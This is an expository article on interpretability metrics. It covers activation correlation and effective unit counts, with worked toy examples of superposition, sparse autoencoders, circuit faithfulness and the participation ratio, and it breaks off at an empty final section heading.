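# Activation correlation and effective unit counts as measures of how readable a neural network is

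## What a readable mechanism is and why cheap measures of it are wanted

Activation correlation and effective unit count are numbers that summarize the internal activity of a trained neural network. Activation correlation is the average strength with which the network's internal parts rise and fall together over a set of inputs. Effective unit count is the number of equally active parts that would give the same spread of activity as the unequally active parts observed. Both measures are used in mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Networks need this translation because people design only the training procedure, which then sets the weights. Researchers often compare two networks on these measures and conclude that the one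 with less correlation, or fewer effective units, has the more readable mechanism.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit (a neuron, or a channel in an image network) computes one of these sums, and its output on a given input is its activation.

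One example is a network that takes five numbers between 0 and 1 as input, each measuring how strongly a line of text shows one property. It has to pass them through a hidden layer of only two units, A and B, and rebuild all five at the output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks of this design in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The weights below are an idealised version, in which the five properties matter equally and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, like the corners of a pentagon.

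| Property | Weight to unit A | Weight to unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Digit | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Bracket | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Question mark | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Web address | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Each output uses the same pair of weights in reverse, subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU. Suppose a line contains a full-strength quotation mark and nothing else. Unit A is then 1 and unit B is 0. The weighted sums at the output are 1.00 for the quotation mark, 0.31 for the digit and the web address, and −0.81 for the other two. After the subtraction and the ReLU, only the quotation-mark output is above zero, at 0.69.

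A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The example network has five, and each is a direction in the plane whose axes are units A and B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal condition, requiring that activity along the direction both predict the property and affect what the network does. Unit A is polysemantic because it responds to all five properties, which are unrelated. A network with five hidden units could give each property its own unit, and those units would be monosemantic.

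### Superposition

Storing five features in two dimensions is an instance of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The superposition hypothesis, set out by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, is that real networks do this on a large scale. A high-dimensional space has room for far more almost-perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones. A network that uses these almost-perpendicular directions behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger network in which every feature has its own unit. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active, like the 0.31 that leaked to the digit output above. The nonlinearity can remove small leaks.

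It cannot remove all interference. A line with both a quotation mark and a bracket puts A at 0.19 and B at 0.59, the same values a digit of strength 0.62 would produce. The digit output therefore turns on, while the outputs for the two properties actually present stay at zero. Such errors matter little when features are rare, because features then seldom appear together. If each of the five properties appears independently in one line in twenty, two or more appear together in about 2% of lines. If each appears in half of all lines, that rises to 81%. The training results of Elhage and colleagues fit this pattern. Their network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were often active, and represented more when features were sparse.

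"Toy Models of Superposition" did not present superposition as a new idea, and credited earlier interpretability papers, the mathematics of compressed sensing and work on population codes in neuroscience. Its contribution was to demonstrate superposition in networks whose features were known, and it said that how much would generalise to real networks was very unclear. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They also point out that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features, so finding such units does not establish superposition.

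### Estimating features and isolating circuits

In a real network nobody has a table of feature directions to consult. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them. It is a small additional network, trained to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a sum of learned directions with few non-zero coefficients. The standard version minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the columns of *D* are the learned directions, *z* holds the coefficients for one input, and λ sets how hard the penalty pushes coefficients towards zero. In the example network with rare features, nearly every pair of activations lies on one of five rays from the origin, and an SAE with five directions should find them. It would still mistake a quotation mark plus a bracket for a digit, since one coefficient of 0.62 costs less than two of 1.

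The estimates are rough on large networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A circuit is the part of a network that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. To test a candidate, a researcher can freeze everything outside it at its average activation and see how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score faithfulness as

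(circuit − all frozen) / (full network − all frozen)

where each term is the network's score on the task in that condition. If the five properties are equally common, A and B both average zero in the example, so freezing a unit means setting it to zero. Unit A alone then reproduces the quotation-mark output perfectly. For the digit, unit B alone gives 0.59 where the full network gives 0.69, a faithfulness of 86%. A researcher content with 85% would report a circuit of one hidden unit, and a researcher who wanted 90% would report two.

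The number of units a circuit needs also depends on the choice of axes. If the pentagon is rotated by 20 degrees, the quotation-mark circuit needs both units for full faithfulness, even though the network's outputs stay the same. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues typically reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something singles out the axes, such as a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. Even for these layers, researchers disagreed in 2026 about how polysemantic neurons are. Arora and colleagues found circuits as sparse in neurons as in SAE features, while *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reported that neurons match learned features only on their strongest activations.

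### Readability as something to test

Readability is how much of a network's mechanism a reader, human or AI, can correctly explain with a given amount of effort. If effort were unlimited, a copy of the weights would count as an explanation, because anyone could work through the network's arithmetic by hand. The standard of correctness comes from Sharkey and colleagues, who define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

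In the simplest test, a reader predicts a unit's activity on new inputs. A reader who had seen only the lines that excite unit A most would call it a quotation-mark detector and would expect zero on a line with a bracket, where the activation is −0.81. For explanations of a whole model, Barez and colleagues propose a similar score, which is how often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation minus how often they do so without it.

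Stating the algorithm is harder. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for small language models they trained on Python code with most weights forced to zero. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings. A neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies the type of mark to where the string must end. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the preceding text. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list as though it were flat. The model did fail this way on longer lists, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation,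 because it predicted an error that nobody had trained into the model.

A reader can also look for the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed level of faithfulness or task performance. Its size is easier to compare across networks than a verbal account, and Gao and colleagues used the average number of edges as their main measure. Because they considered circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", they also interpreted some of the circuits by hand.

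### Why researchers substitute statistics

That manual work took roughly a researcher-day per circuit, in models built to be legible and on three tasks chosen because they seemed simple. Studies with human readers are also slow and expensive, and Barez and colleagues warn that the readers' expertise can distort the result, because an explanation clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a specialist in another field. Automated circuit search removes some of the labour, but it still has to rank many connections (32,491 in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model), and somebody must then describe what the ones it keeps do.

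Comparing training methods requires many networks. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tested mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience in networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. On one task, it compared dozens of combinations of mechanisms, with 20 training runs each. If one researcher spent a day reading each network, the work would take three years or more. Computing the correlations among all 499,500 pairs of units in such a layer takes one pass over the data and a matrix multiplication. It requires no human reader or labels, and the same code run on the same activations gives the same answer. For screening large numbers of networks, there may be no practical alternative.

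### The inference in three steps

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, observes that researchers increasingly treat tidy internal statistics as evidence that a network will be easier to reverse-engineer, and knew of no earlier controlled test of the link to circuits. The inference has three steps:

1. The metric differs between two networks.
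2. The difference reflects less mixing of features.
3. Less mixing makes the mechanism easier to read.

The claim that the metric differs holds only if the gap is larger than chance would produce. The metric will usually differ between two networks trained the same way from different random weights, and between two samples of inputs to the same network.

Inferring mixing from the metric can fail even without noise. Suppose the five properties in the example occur independently and vary equally. The correlation between units A and B is then exactly zero, because the pentagon's symmetry makes the positive and negative contributions cancel. A network with five monosemantic units also scores zero, so the correlation cannot distinguish a network that mixes every feature from one that mixes none. Units that each respond to a single feature can still correlate, as the five-unit network's digit and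 web-address units will if web addresses tend to contain digits. A network can also mix less by dropping features, as the toy networks did when features were often active, and it is then simpler partly because it represents less.

A real reduction in mixing might still not make a network easier to read. Sharkey and colleagues describe the extreme case of an SAE enlarged until each direction represents a single data point, which is as sparse as possible but explains nothing. Even when features are separate, the reader still has to work out how the weights combine them into an algorithm. Elimadi found that a GPT-2 Small model trained to withstand small adversarial perturbations had 26% fewer SAE features active on a task, but its circuit was smaller only at a faithfulness of 90% or more.

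### Numbers without an agreed formula

"Entanglement" and "effective unit count" have no agreed formula, so a reported value can't be interpreted without the formula used. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, proposed that conventional training produces "fractured entangled representations". Their evidence came from comparing networks that produce nearly the same image but have very different internal activity. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes entangled representations in words, as activation patterns that are asymmetric, high-frequency and unrelated to the structure of the image. Leon cites the same hypothesis, but the closest quantity he reports is the mean absolute correlation between units, which he interprets as redundancy. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition through the entropy of SAE features. A network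 could improve on any one of these and get worse on another.

Effective unit counts vary just as much with the definition used. Suppose one unit in the five-unit network carries 60% of the total activity and the other four carry 10% each. The participation ratio, which is the squared sum of the shares divided by the sum of their squares, gives 2.5 effective units. The exponential of the shares' entropy gives 3.4. Counting every unit with more than 5% of the activity gives 5.

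These measures also depend on cutoffs and exclusions. Leon treats a unit as active above 0.0001 on one task and above 0.0000001 on the other, and excludes units with negligible variance from the correlation. In one configuration 83% of the units were dead, so the reported correlation of 0.129 covers at most about a sixth of the layer's units.

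## Measuring correlation between units

Anyone who can read a network's activations can compute an average correlation like Leon's 0.129 in five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a set of *N* inputs.
2. Run the network on the inputs and record the activations in a table *H*, with one row per input and one column per unit.
3. Drop the units whose activation hardly varies. A constant unit has a standard deviation of zero, and the next step divides by it.
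4. For each pair of remaining units *u* and *v*, compute the Pearson correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1.
5. Average *r* over all pairs. Leave out the diagonal of the correlation matrix, where each unit meets itself and always scores 1.

The formula in step 4 is

r_uv = Σᵢ (H_iu − m_u)(H_iv − m_v) / √[ Σᵢ (H_iu − m_u)² · Σᵢ (H_iv − m_v)² ]

where m_u is the mean activation of unit *u* and the sums run over inputs. The result of step 5 is the layer's off-diagonal correlation.

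### Signed, absolute and squared averages

Suppose three units have pairwise correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. There are three ways to average them:

- Signed: (0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.067
- Absolute: (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.20
- Squared: (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.047

The signed average lets positive and negative correlations cancel. In a layer of 100 units where 50 copy one signal and the other 50 copy its negative, the signed average is −0.01, although a single number per input describes the whole layer. The absolute average is 1. For *K* units it is

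C_abs = [2 / K(K − 1)] · Σ |r_uv|

with each pair counted once.

The average absolute correlation and the average squared correlation can rank two layers differently. Suppose each layer has 100 units. In the first, every pair correlates at 0.1. In the second, the units form 20 groups of five exact copies, with no correlation between groups. The absolute average is 0.10 for the first layer and 0.04 for the second. The squared average is 0.01 for the first and 0.04 for the second, because squaring gives more weight to the few strong pairs. Leon reports the absolute average but penalises the squared one during training. The squared average also determines the participation ratio of the correlation matrix, one of the effective unit counts. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) avoids the choice by plotting the whole distribution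 of absolute correlations, which is safer when there is room for a figure.

Some published formulas look like these averages but give different results. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) scores how alike the units in a cluster are by averaging the whole signed correlation matrix, including the diagonal. The three units above would score 0.38 with this formula. A cluster of *n* uncorrelated units would score 1/*n*, so units in small clusters look more alike than units in large ones.

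*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) averages absolute covariances. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two units' standard deviations, so doubling every activation multiplies the average by four but leaves the correlations unchanged. Li and colleagues preferred correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. In their image networks, the mean activations of the most and least active units in a layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, so a few strongly active units could dominate a covariance average.

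### Choices that move the number

**Before or after the nonlinearity.** The correlation between two units' weighted sums (their pre-activations) can differ from the correlation between their outputs. If two pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero, ReLU turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.43 and a correlation of −0.5 into −0.31. In *Neuronal Correlation*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2022) compared the average correlation before and after the nonlinearity in networks with four hidden layers of 30 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, and found small gaps, particularly with the smoother tanh nonlinearity. A gap that is small relative to the correlation can still be as large as the difference between two networks, so a comparison has to measure both networks at the same point. Shi and colleagues used pre-activations and Leon used outputs, which makes their values hard to compare.

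The correlation between two units depends on both the network and the dataset. For units with incoming weight vectors w_u and w_v, the covariance of the pre-activations is w_uᵀ Σ w_v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the previous layer's activations. When those activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation equals the cosine of the angle between the weight vectors, so it is zero for perpendicular vectors like those of units A and B in the pentagon network. Other inputs would change Σ and could give the same two units a different correlation.

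**Positions.** Language models produce activations at every token (a word or piece of a word), and convolutional image networks produce them at every location in the image. Researchers turn these into columns of *H* in different ways. Li and colleagues treat each location in each image as a separate observation. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) first reduces each channel's map to one number per image.

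The correlation between two channels can depend heavily on whether we treat each location as a separate sample or take each channel's maximum per image. Suppose half of all images contain a face, and in those images one channel fires at a single location for the eyes and another fires at a different location for the mouth. On a 13 × 13 grid, the first method gives a correlation of −0.003 and the second gives 1.

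For language models, *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) correlates units across the tokens of one text, then trains a small model to predict, from the resulting correlation matrix, how well the language model predicts that text. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) correlates units across image and text tokens together. Mixing the two kinds of token can create correlation. For example, suppose two units each average 2 on image tokens and 0 on text tokens, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind. Even if the units are uncorrelated within each kind, their correlation across an equal mix is 0.5.

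**Dead and rarely active units.** Jin and colleagues keep dead ReLU units in the average and in effect treat two of them as uncorrelated, so each such pair adds a zero. The way dead units are handled can change which of two networks has the higher average correlation. Leon's configuration with 83% dead units scored 0.129, and another on the same task, with 14% dead units, scored 0.051. If every pair with a dead unit counted as zero, the averages would be roughly 0.004 and 0.038. Reports of correlation should therefore include the number of surviving units.

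Rarely active units remain after the exclusion, but negative correlations between them can only be small. Two units that each fire at full strength on half of the inputs, and never together, have a correlation of −1. If each fires on only 1% of inputs, again never together, the correlation is about −0.01. Sparser firing can therefore lower the average absolute correlation even when the units still never fire together. Correlations between rarely active units are also more sensitive to sampling error. If two units each fire on 10 of 10,000 inputs, a single shared input raises their correlation from about zero to 0.10.

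### Correlation is not the same as mixing

Let f₁ and f₂ be two independent features with equal variance, and let two units carry them rotated by 45 degrees:

A = (f₁ + f₂)/√2  B = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

The covariance of A and B is half the difference between the features' variances, which is zero here. Like the pentagon's units, A and B are polysemantic but score the same as units that each represent one feature. If f₁ had four times the variance of f₂, the same rotation would give a correlation of 0.6. The score would change because the features' variances differ, even though the amount of mixing is the same.

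A better measure of dependence would not help if the features are Gaussian, because A and B are then fully independent and nothing in their activations distinguishes them from a pair of clean units. If the features are sparse, A and B are dependent, because they have equal magnitude whenever only one feature is active. Correlation misses this because their signs agree for f₁ and disagree for f₂. Something like this rotation seems to occur in practice. Li and colleagues found that separately trained networks learned groups of units that spanned similar low-dimensional subspaces, although the individual units within those groups differed.

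Correlation can also err in the opposite direction, making a readable network look entangled because it contains duplicate units. Two copies of a clean unit correlate at 1, but a reader who understands one also understands the other. Suppose a network has two identical units for each of the five text properties from the earlier example, and the properties occur independently. Five of its 45 pairs correlate at 1 and the rest at 0, so the average absolute correlation is 0.11. The pentagon network scores 0, so ranking the two by correlation would wrongly rate it as less entangled, even though its units mix properties.

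A network may also split one variable across two units because ReLU cannot output negative numbers. One unit computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first gives back x. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, each unit has mean 1/√(2π) and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π). Their product is always zero, because at most one is active at a time, so their covariance is −1/(2π). The correlation is therefore

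−(1/2π) / (1/2 − 1/2π) = −1/(π − 1) ≈ −0.47

An absolute average counts this as substantial entanglement, although one sentence explains the mechanism.

Features that occur together, like the digits and web addresses earlier, can change this comparison. Suppose each of the five properties appears at full strength in 10% of lines, and half of the lines with a bracket also contain a digit, as might happen in program code. A clean digit unit and a clean bracket unit then correlate at 0.44. In a network with one unit per property, this is the only correlated pair of ten, so the absolute average is 0.04. On the same data, the pentagon network's score rises from 0 to 0.10. The two networks no longer tie, and the clean network scores lower, although neither network's weights have changed.

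Correlation detects linear redundancy between pairs of units. The square of *r* is the share of one unit's variance that a straight-line function of the other can predict. This is useful for finding duplicates or deciding whether two units need separate explanations. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) similarly use pairwise correlations in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* to list related components in two image networks and in GPT-2. They specify that the resulting labels describe statistical co-activation, not causal mechanisms.

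*Quantum Versus Classical Machine Learning for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2026), which uses the same statistic on brain scans, identifies two kinds of relationship that correlation can miss. The first is nonlinear. If x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x and x² have a correlation of zero, although x determines x². The second involves more than two variables. If two units independently output +1 or −1 with equal probability and a third outputs their product, every pair is uncorrelated, yet any two of the units determine the third. Linear redundancy can also be hard to see in pairs. A unit that sums 100 independent, equally variable units adds no new information, but its correlation with each of them is only 0.1.

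Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, can detect nonlinear relationships between two units. When Li and colleagues used it instead of correlation to match units across networks, seven of the eight best matches in the first layer stayed the same. Correlation was therefore adequate for finding near-identical units in that layer. This comparison does not show whether a unit mixes features.

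### How researchers have used it

Li and colleagues tested whether networks trained from different random weights learn the same features. They trained four image classifiers of the same design and correlated every pair of units in the same layer, both within and between networks. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no correlation above 0.5 with any unit in a second network. In the fourth layer, the share was 92%. Grouping units by correlation also showed that networks differ in how many near-copies of a unit they contain. For example, four units in one network and three in another responded to green objects. Correlation can answer such questions about redundancy. But the number of near-copies varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which is a reason not to treat a layer's average correlation as a measure of mixing.

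Jin and colleagues reduced the matrix to a single score, neuronal correlation, which they defined as its absolute average. They measured it in the last hidden layer and proposed it as an indicator of how well a network generalises to new data. Across three fully connected digit classifiers, the correlation rose from about 0.22 to 0.32 to 0.40, and the gap between training and test performance grew in the same order. Each result was an average over five training runs.

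The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule, because the three networks also differed in depth and width. They had two, three and four hidden layers, with 10, 40 and 30 units in the measured layer, so any effect of depth or width would look like an effect of correlation. The paper does not test readability, and good generalisation would not show that a network is readable, since a network can generalise well with features nobody can describe.

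A more elaborate score comes from Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*. They ask whether the off-diagonal entries look like random noise. Their main definition rescales each correlation, measured on *N* inputs, as

z = √(N − 3) · atanh(r)

If two units are truly uncorrelated, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The redundancy index is the energy distance between the observed z values and that distribution:

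2E|Z − G| − E|Z − Z′| − E|G − G′|

Here Z and Z′ are independent draws from the observed values, G and G′ are independent draws from the standard normal, and E denotes an average. The index is zero when the two distributions match.

The rescaling includes √*N*, so the index depends on the number of inputs, *N*. If every pair of units has a true correlation of 0.05, the expected index is about 0.14 with 100 inputs and about 7.8 with 10,000. The index therefore works more like a test of whether any correlation exists than a measure of how much there is, and two values are comparable only at the same *N*.

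The paper's printed algorithm instead takes the weights of an extra linear layer (the coupling matrix) trained on the hidden units, subtracts the median of the off-diagonal weights and divides by a robust estimate of their spread. This removes the overall strength of the coupling and leaves only the shape of the distribution, so normally distributed weights score near zero whether their standard deviation is 0.001 or 0.5. Yavuz and Yanikoglu call this an engineering variant, but they describe several of their experiments as measuring the learned coupling matrix, so it is unclear which version produced their results.

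Across hundreds of small networks trained on variants of the handwritten-digit data and on clothing images, nearly all the accurate ones had an index below 0.01, and those above 0.012 generalised poorly. The threshold did not carry over to CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. The best two-layer network there, with 38% accuracy, had 4,608 units in each layer, and the first-layer index in networks that wide often climbed to between 1.0 and 1.2 during training. Yavuz and Yanikoglu conclude that some redundancy can be beneficial. When computed from correlations, the index has the same weakness as the plain average for judging readability, because rotated features give r = 0 and look like noise.

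Shi and colleagues come closer to testing correlation against internal organisation. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five arithmetic tasks at once, with a penalty that pushed weights towards zero. They then removed or perturbed individual weights to estimate how much each mattered for each task, and scored each layer from 0 to 1 on how far its important weights served a single task. In the deepest of the three hidden-layer weight blocks, the median score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a moderately strong one.

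Changes in correlation did not match changes in specialisation. A mild penalty produced more near-zero correlations, most clearly in the first hidden layer, where specialisation changed least. Stronger penalties shifted the deeper layers towards intermediate correlations, possibly because the activations of units serving the same task rise and fall together. These results come from only four training runs per setting, and a weight that serves one task is not the same as a unit that represents one feature. Even so, a researcher looking only for lower correlation would probably have missed the specialisation in the deepest layer.

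## Counting effective units

An effective unit count summarises a list of unequal amounts, such as the average activity of each unit in a layer or the variance along each direction in activation space. Dividing every amount by the total gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1.

### Formulas for the count

For four units with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the three formulas from the opening section give:

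- Threshold count: the number of shares above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 1%, this is 4.
- Participation ratio: 1 / Σp² = 1 / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156 + 0.0156) = 2.91
- Exponential of the Shannon entropy: exp(−Σ p ln p) = exp(1.213) = 3.36

Ecologists use the same formulas to count species, and call the participation ratio the inverse Simpson index. In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost (2006) converts any index of concentration into a count by finding how many equally common species would give the same value of the index. If *D* species are equally common, each has a share of 1/*D*, so Σp² is 1/*D* and the entropy is ln *D*. Solving for *D* gives the participation ratio in the first case and the exponential of the entropy in the second.

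Both belong to a family called the Hill numbers. The Hill number of order *a* is

D_a = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1 − a))

Order 2 is the participation ratio. At order 1 the exponent is undefined, but the count approaches the exponential of the entropy as the order approaches 1. Order 0 counts every share above zero. As the order grows without limit, the count approaches 1 divided by the largest share, which gives a count of 2 in the example. Higher orders give more weight to large shares, so the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy count for the same shares. A threshold count with a positive cutoff is outside the family and can jump. In the example, raising the cutoff from 12% to 13% lowers the count from 4 to 2.

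The choice of order also changes the count on real data. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, applied several formulas to the correlations among 30 personality scores from 617,180 people. The entropy count was 17.5, the participation ratio was 10.8, and the count from the largest share alone was 4.4. Del Giudice recommends the entropy count for general use and the participation ratio as a more conservative estimate. He advises against another published formula, the number of variables minus the variance of the eigenvalues, because it overestimates. For example, it gives 3.5 for shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, although only three of them are above zero.

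### Units and directions

The formulas apply to any non-negative amounts, so two papers can use the same formula and count different things. Counting units requires one amount per unit, which can be its activation mass (average absolute activation over the dataset), the norm of its incoming weights, or its ablation effect (how much removing the unit changes the output).

Counts of directions start from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. Researchers often count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance. With the shares above, three directions reach 85%, but reaching 90% requires all four. *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*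 (Janik and Witaszczyk, 2020) avoids choosing a cutoff by defining the effective dimension as the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares.

The similar-sounding effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced in *The Effective Rank*, applies the same formula to a matrix's singular values. For a table of centred activations, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so their shares are more even. Variance shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 give an effective dimension of 3.36 but an effective rank of 3.83. The effective rank of the covariance matrix equals the effective dimension.

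The participation ratio also depends on whether each unit's mean is subtracted first, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes the two versions. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their means can be large. If 100 uncorrelated units each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the participation ratio is 100 if the means are subtracted and 3.9 if they are not, because the shared mean then acts as one dominant direction.

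Two changes help show what each count depends on. The first describes the same activations with rotated axes. The second rescales a single ReLU unit without changing the network's outputs, for example by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10.

| Amounts behind the shares | Does rotation change the count? | Does rescaling one unit change it? | Question the count answers |
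|---|---|---|---|
| Activation mass of each unit | Yes | Yes | Over how many units is activity spread? |
| Incoming weight norm of each unit | Yes | Yes | How many units have large weights? |
| Ablation effect of each unit | Yes | No | On how many units, removed one at a time, does the output depend? |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | No | Yes | Over how many directions is variance spread? |
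| Eigenvalues of the correlation matrix | Yes | No | How many uncorrelated units would be equally redundant, if every unit had the same variance? |

In the rotated pair from the previous section, when f₁ has four times the variance of f₂, the covariance eigenvalues are in the ratio 4 to 1 and the participation ratio is 25/17, or 1.47, whichever axes we use. With the correlation matrix, the participation ratio depends on the axes. It is 2 for two clean units and 1.47 for the units rotated by 45 degrees, which correlate at 0.6.

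Rescaling every unit by the same factor doesn't change the shares, but it can change a threshold count if the cutoff is an absolute activation, like Leon's 0.0001, instead of a share of the total. Splitting every unit into two half-strength copies doubles the count by activation mass but leaves both eigenvalue counts unchanged.

An effective count of directions can differ from the number of features and from the number of variables needed to describe the activations. The pentagon network, for example, represents five features, but its count is 2 when they are independent and equally variable. Counting the features requires an estimate of what they are, such as one from an SAE. The count can also exceed the number of variables. If two units output the sine and cosine of one angle that varies evenly around a circle, the count is 2 although one variable determines both outputs. Del Giudice makes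 the same distinction between effective and intrinsic dimension, and points out that noise raises the effective count by weakening correlations. For example, 64 units that copy one signal have a count of 1, but adding independent noise as strong as the signal to each copy lowers the correlations to 0.5 and raises the count to 3.8.

### How correlation determines the participation ratio

For standardised activations, the participation ratio depends only on the number of units and their average squared correlation. Standardising scales each of *n* units to mean 0 and variance 1, so the covariance matrix is the correlation matrix and every diagonal entry is 1.

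1. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here is *n*.
2. For a symmetric matrix, the squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes *n*. The other n(n − 1) entries contribute n(n − 1)q, where *q* is the mean squared off-diagonal correlation.
3. The participation ratio is the square of the first sum divided by the second:

n² / [n + n(n − 1)q] = n / [1 + (n − 1)q]

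Suppose a layer has 64 units and a change in training lowers *q* from 0.040 to 0.036. The participation ratio rises from 64/3.52 = 18.2 to 64/3.268 = 19.6.

A paper that reports changes in both *q* and this participation ratio has reported one finding twice. A reader can calculate the ratio from *n* and *q* without seeing the activations, so it isn't independent evidence. When both networks have the same units, a lower *q* means a higher participation ratio, and so more effective directions. Less correlation and fewer effective directions therefore can't be used together as signs of a cleaner network, because they require opposite changes in *q*.

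Neuroscience has long used versions of this result. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, derived it for neurons that all correlate at the same value ρ, in which case *q* is ρ². Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, give a form that also covers neurons with unequal variances:

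n / [1 + v² + (n − 1)(m² + s²)]

Here *v* is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, *m* is the mean of their covariances and *s* is the standard deviation of those covariances, each divided by the average variance. Standardising makes *v* zero and m² + s² equal to *q*. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, Dahmen and colleagues found that *s* was much larger than *m* within each state of brain activity. Many weak correlations of differing size and sign had lowered the count, and most of them would have cancelled out in a signed average.

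When a paper does report that correlation and the effective count both fell, the two numbers must rest on different ingredients. There are several ways this can happen:

- The paper averages absolute correlations. In the previous section, this average was lower for 20 groups of five exact copies than for 100 units that all correlate at 0.1. The participation ratio is lower for the copies too, 20 against 50.
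- Units have died. If 24 of the 64 units drop out of the calculation while *q* falls from 0.040 to 0.036, the count falls from 18.2 to 16.6.
- The count uses raw covariances. A few units with large variances then dominate it. For example, 64 uncorrelated units count as 64 if their variances are equal, but as 32 if *v* is 1.
- The count is of units and not directions, in which case the identity says nothing about it.

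The entropy count depends on more than *n* and *q*, so it can add some information about the shape of the spectrum. But it is computed from the same eigenvalues, so it is still weak independent confirmation.

The identity can also be used to check published results. The mean squared correlation is at least the square of the mean absolute correlation, so the mean absolute correlation sets an upper limit on the participation ratio. For Leon's two configurations, the averages given earlier allow at most about 45 effective directions among the roughly 170 live units of the first, and about 266 among the roughly 860 of the second. The actual counts could be much lower.

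### Comparing layers of different widths

With *q* fixed, each added unit raises the participation ratio by less. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* gives the limit for a very large population, which is 1/*q* for standardised activations. If *q* is 0.04, the ratio can never exceed 25. It is 18.2 for a layer of 64 units, or 28% of the layer's width, and 24.4 for a layer of 1,000 units, or 2.4%. Dividing the ratio by the width would make the wide layer look far more compact, although both layers have the same average squared correlation.

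Dahmen and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on recordings of the mouse frontal cortex. They used random samples of 275 neurons to predict the participation ratio for up to 10,000, and on average the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction. The extrapolation may fail across trained networks of different widths, because retraining at a new width can change *q*. To compare two widths, a researcher can instead draw the same number of units at random from each layer.

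The count also usually differs from the number of groups of related units. Mazzucato and colleagues considered clusters of neurons with a correlation of ρ within each cluster and zero between clusters. The upper limit on the count is then the number of clusters divided by ρ². Five clusters with ρ = 0.5 can produce a count of up to 20, and the count is 5 only if the neurons in each cluster are exact copies of one another.

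### What a lower count can mean

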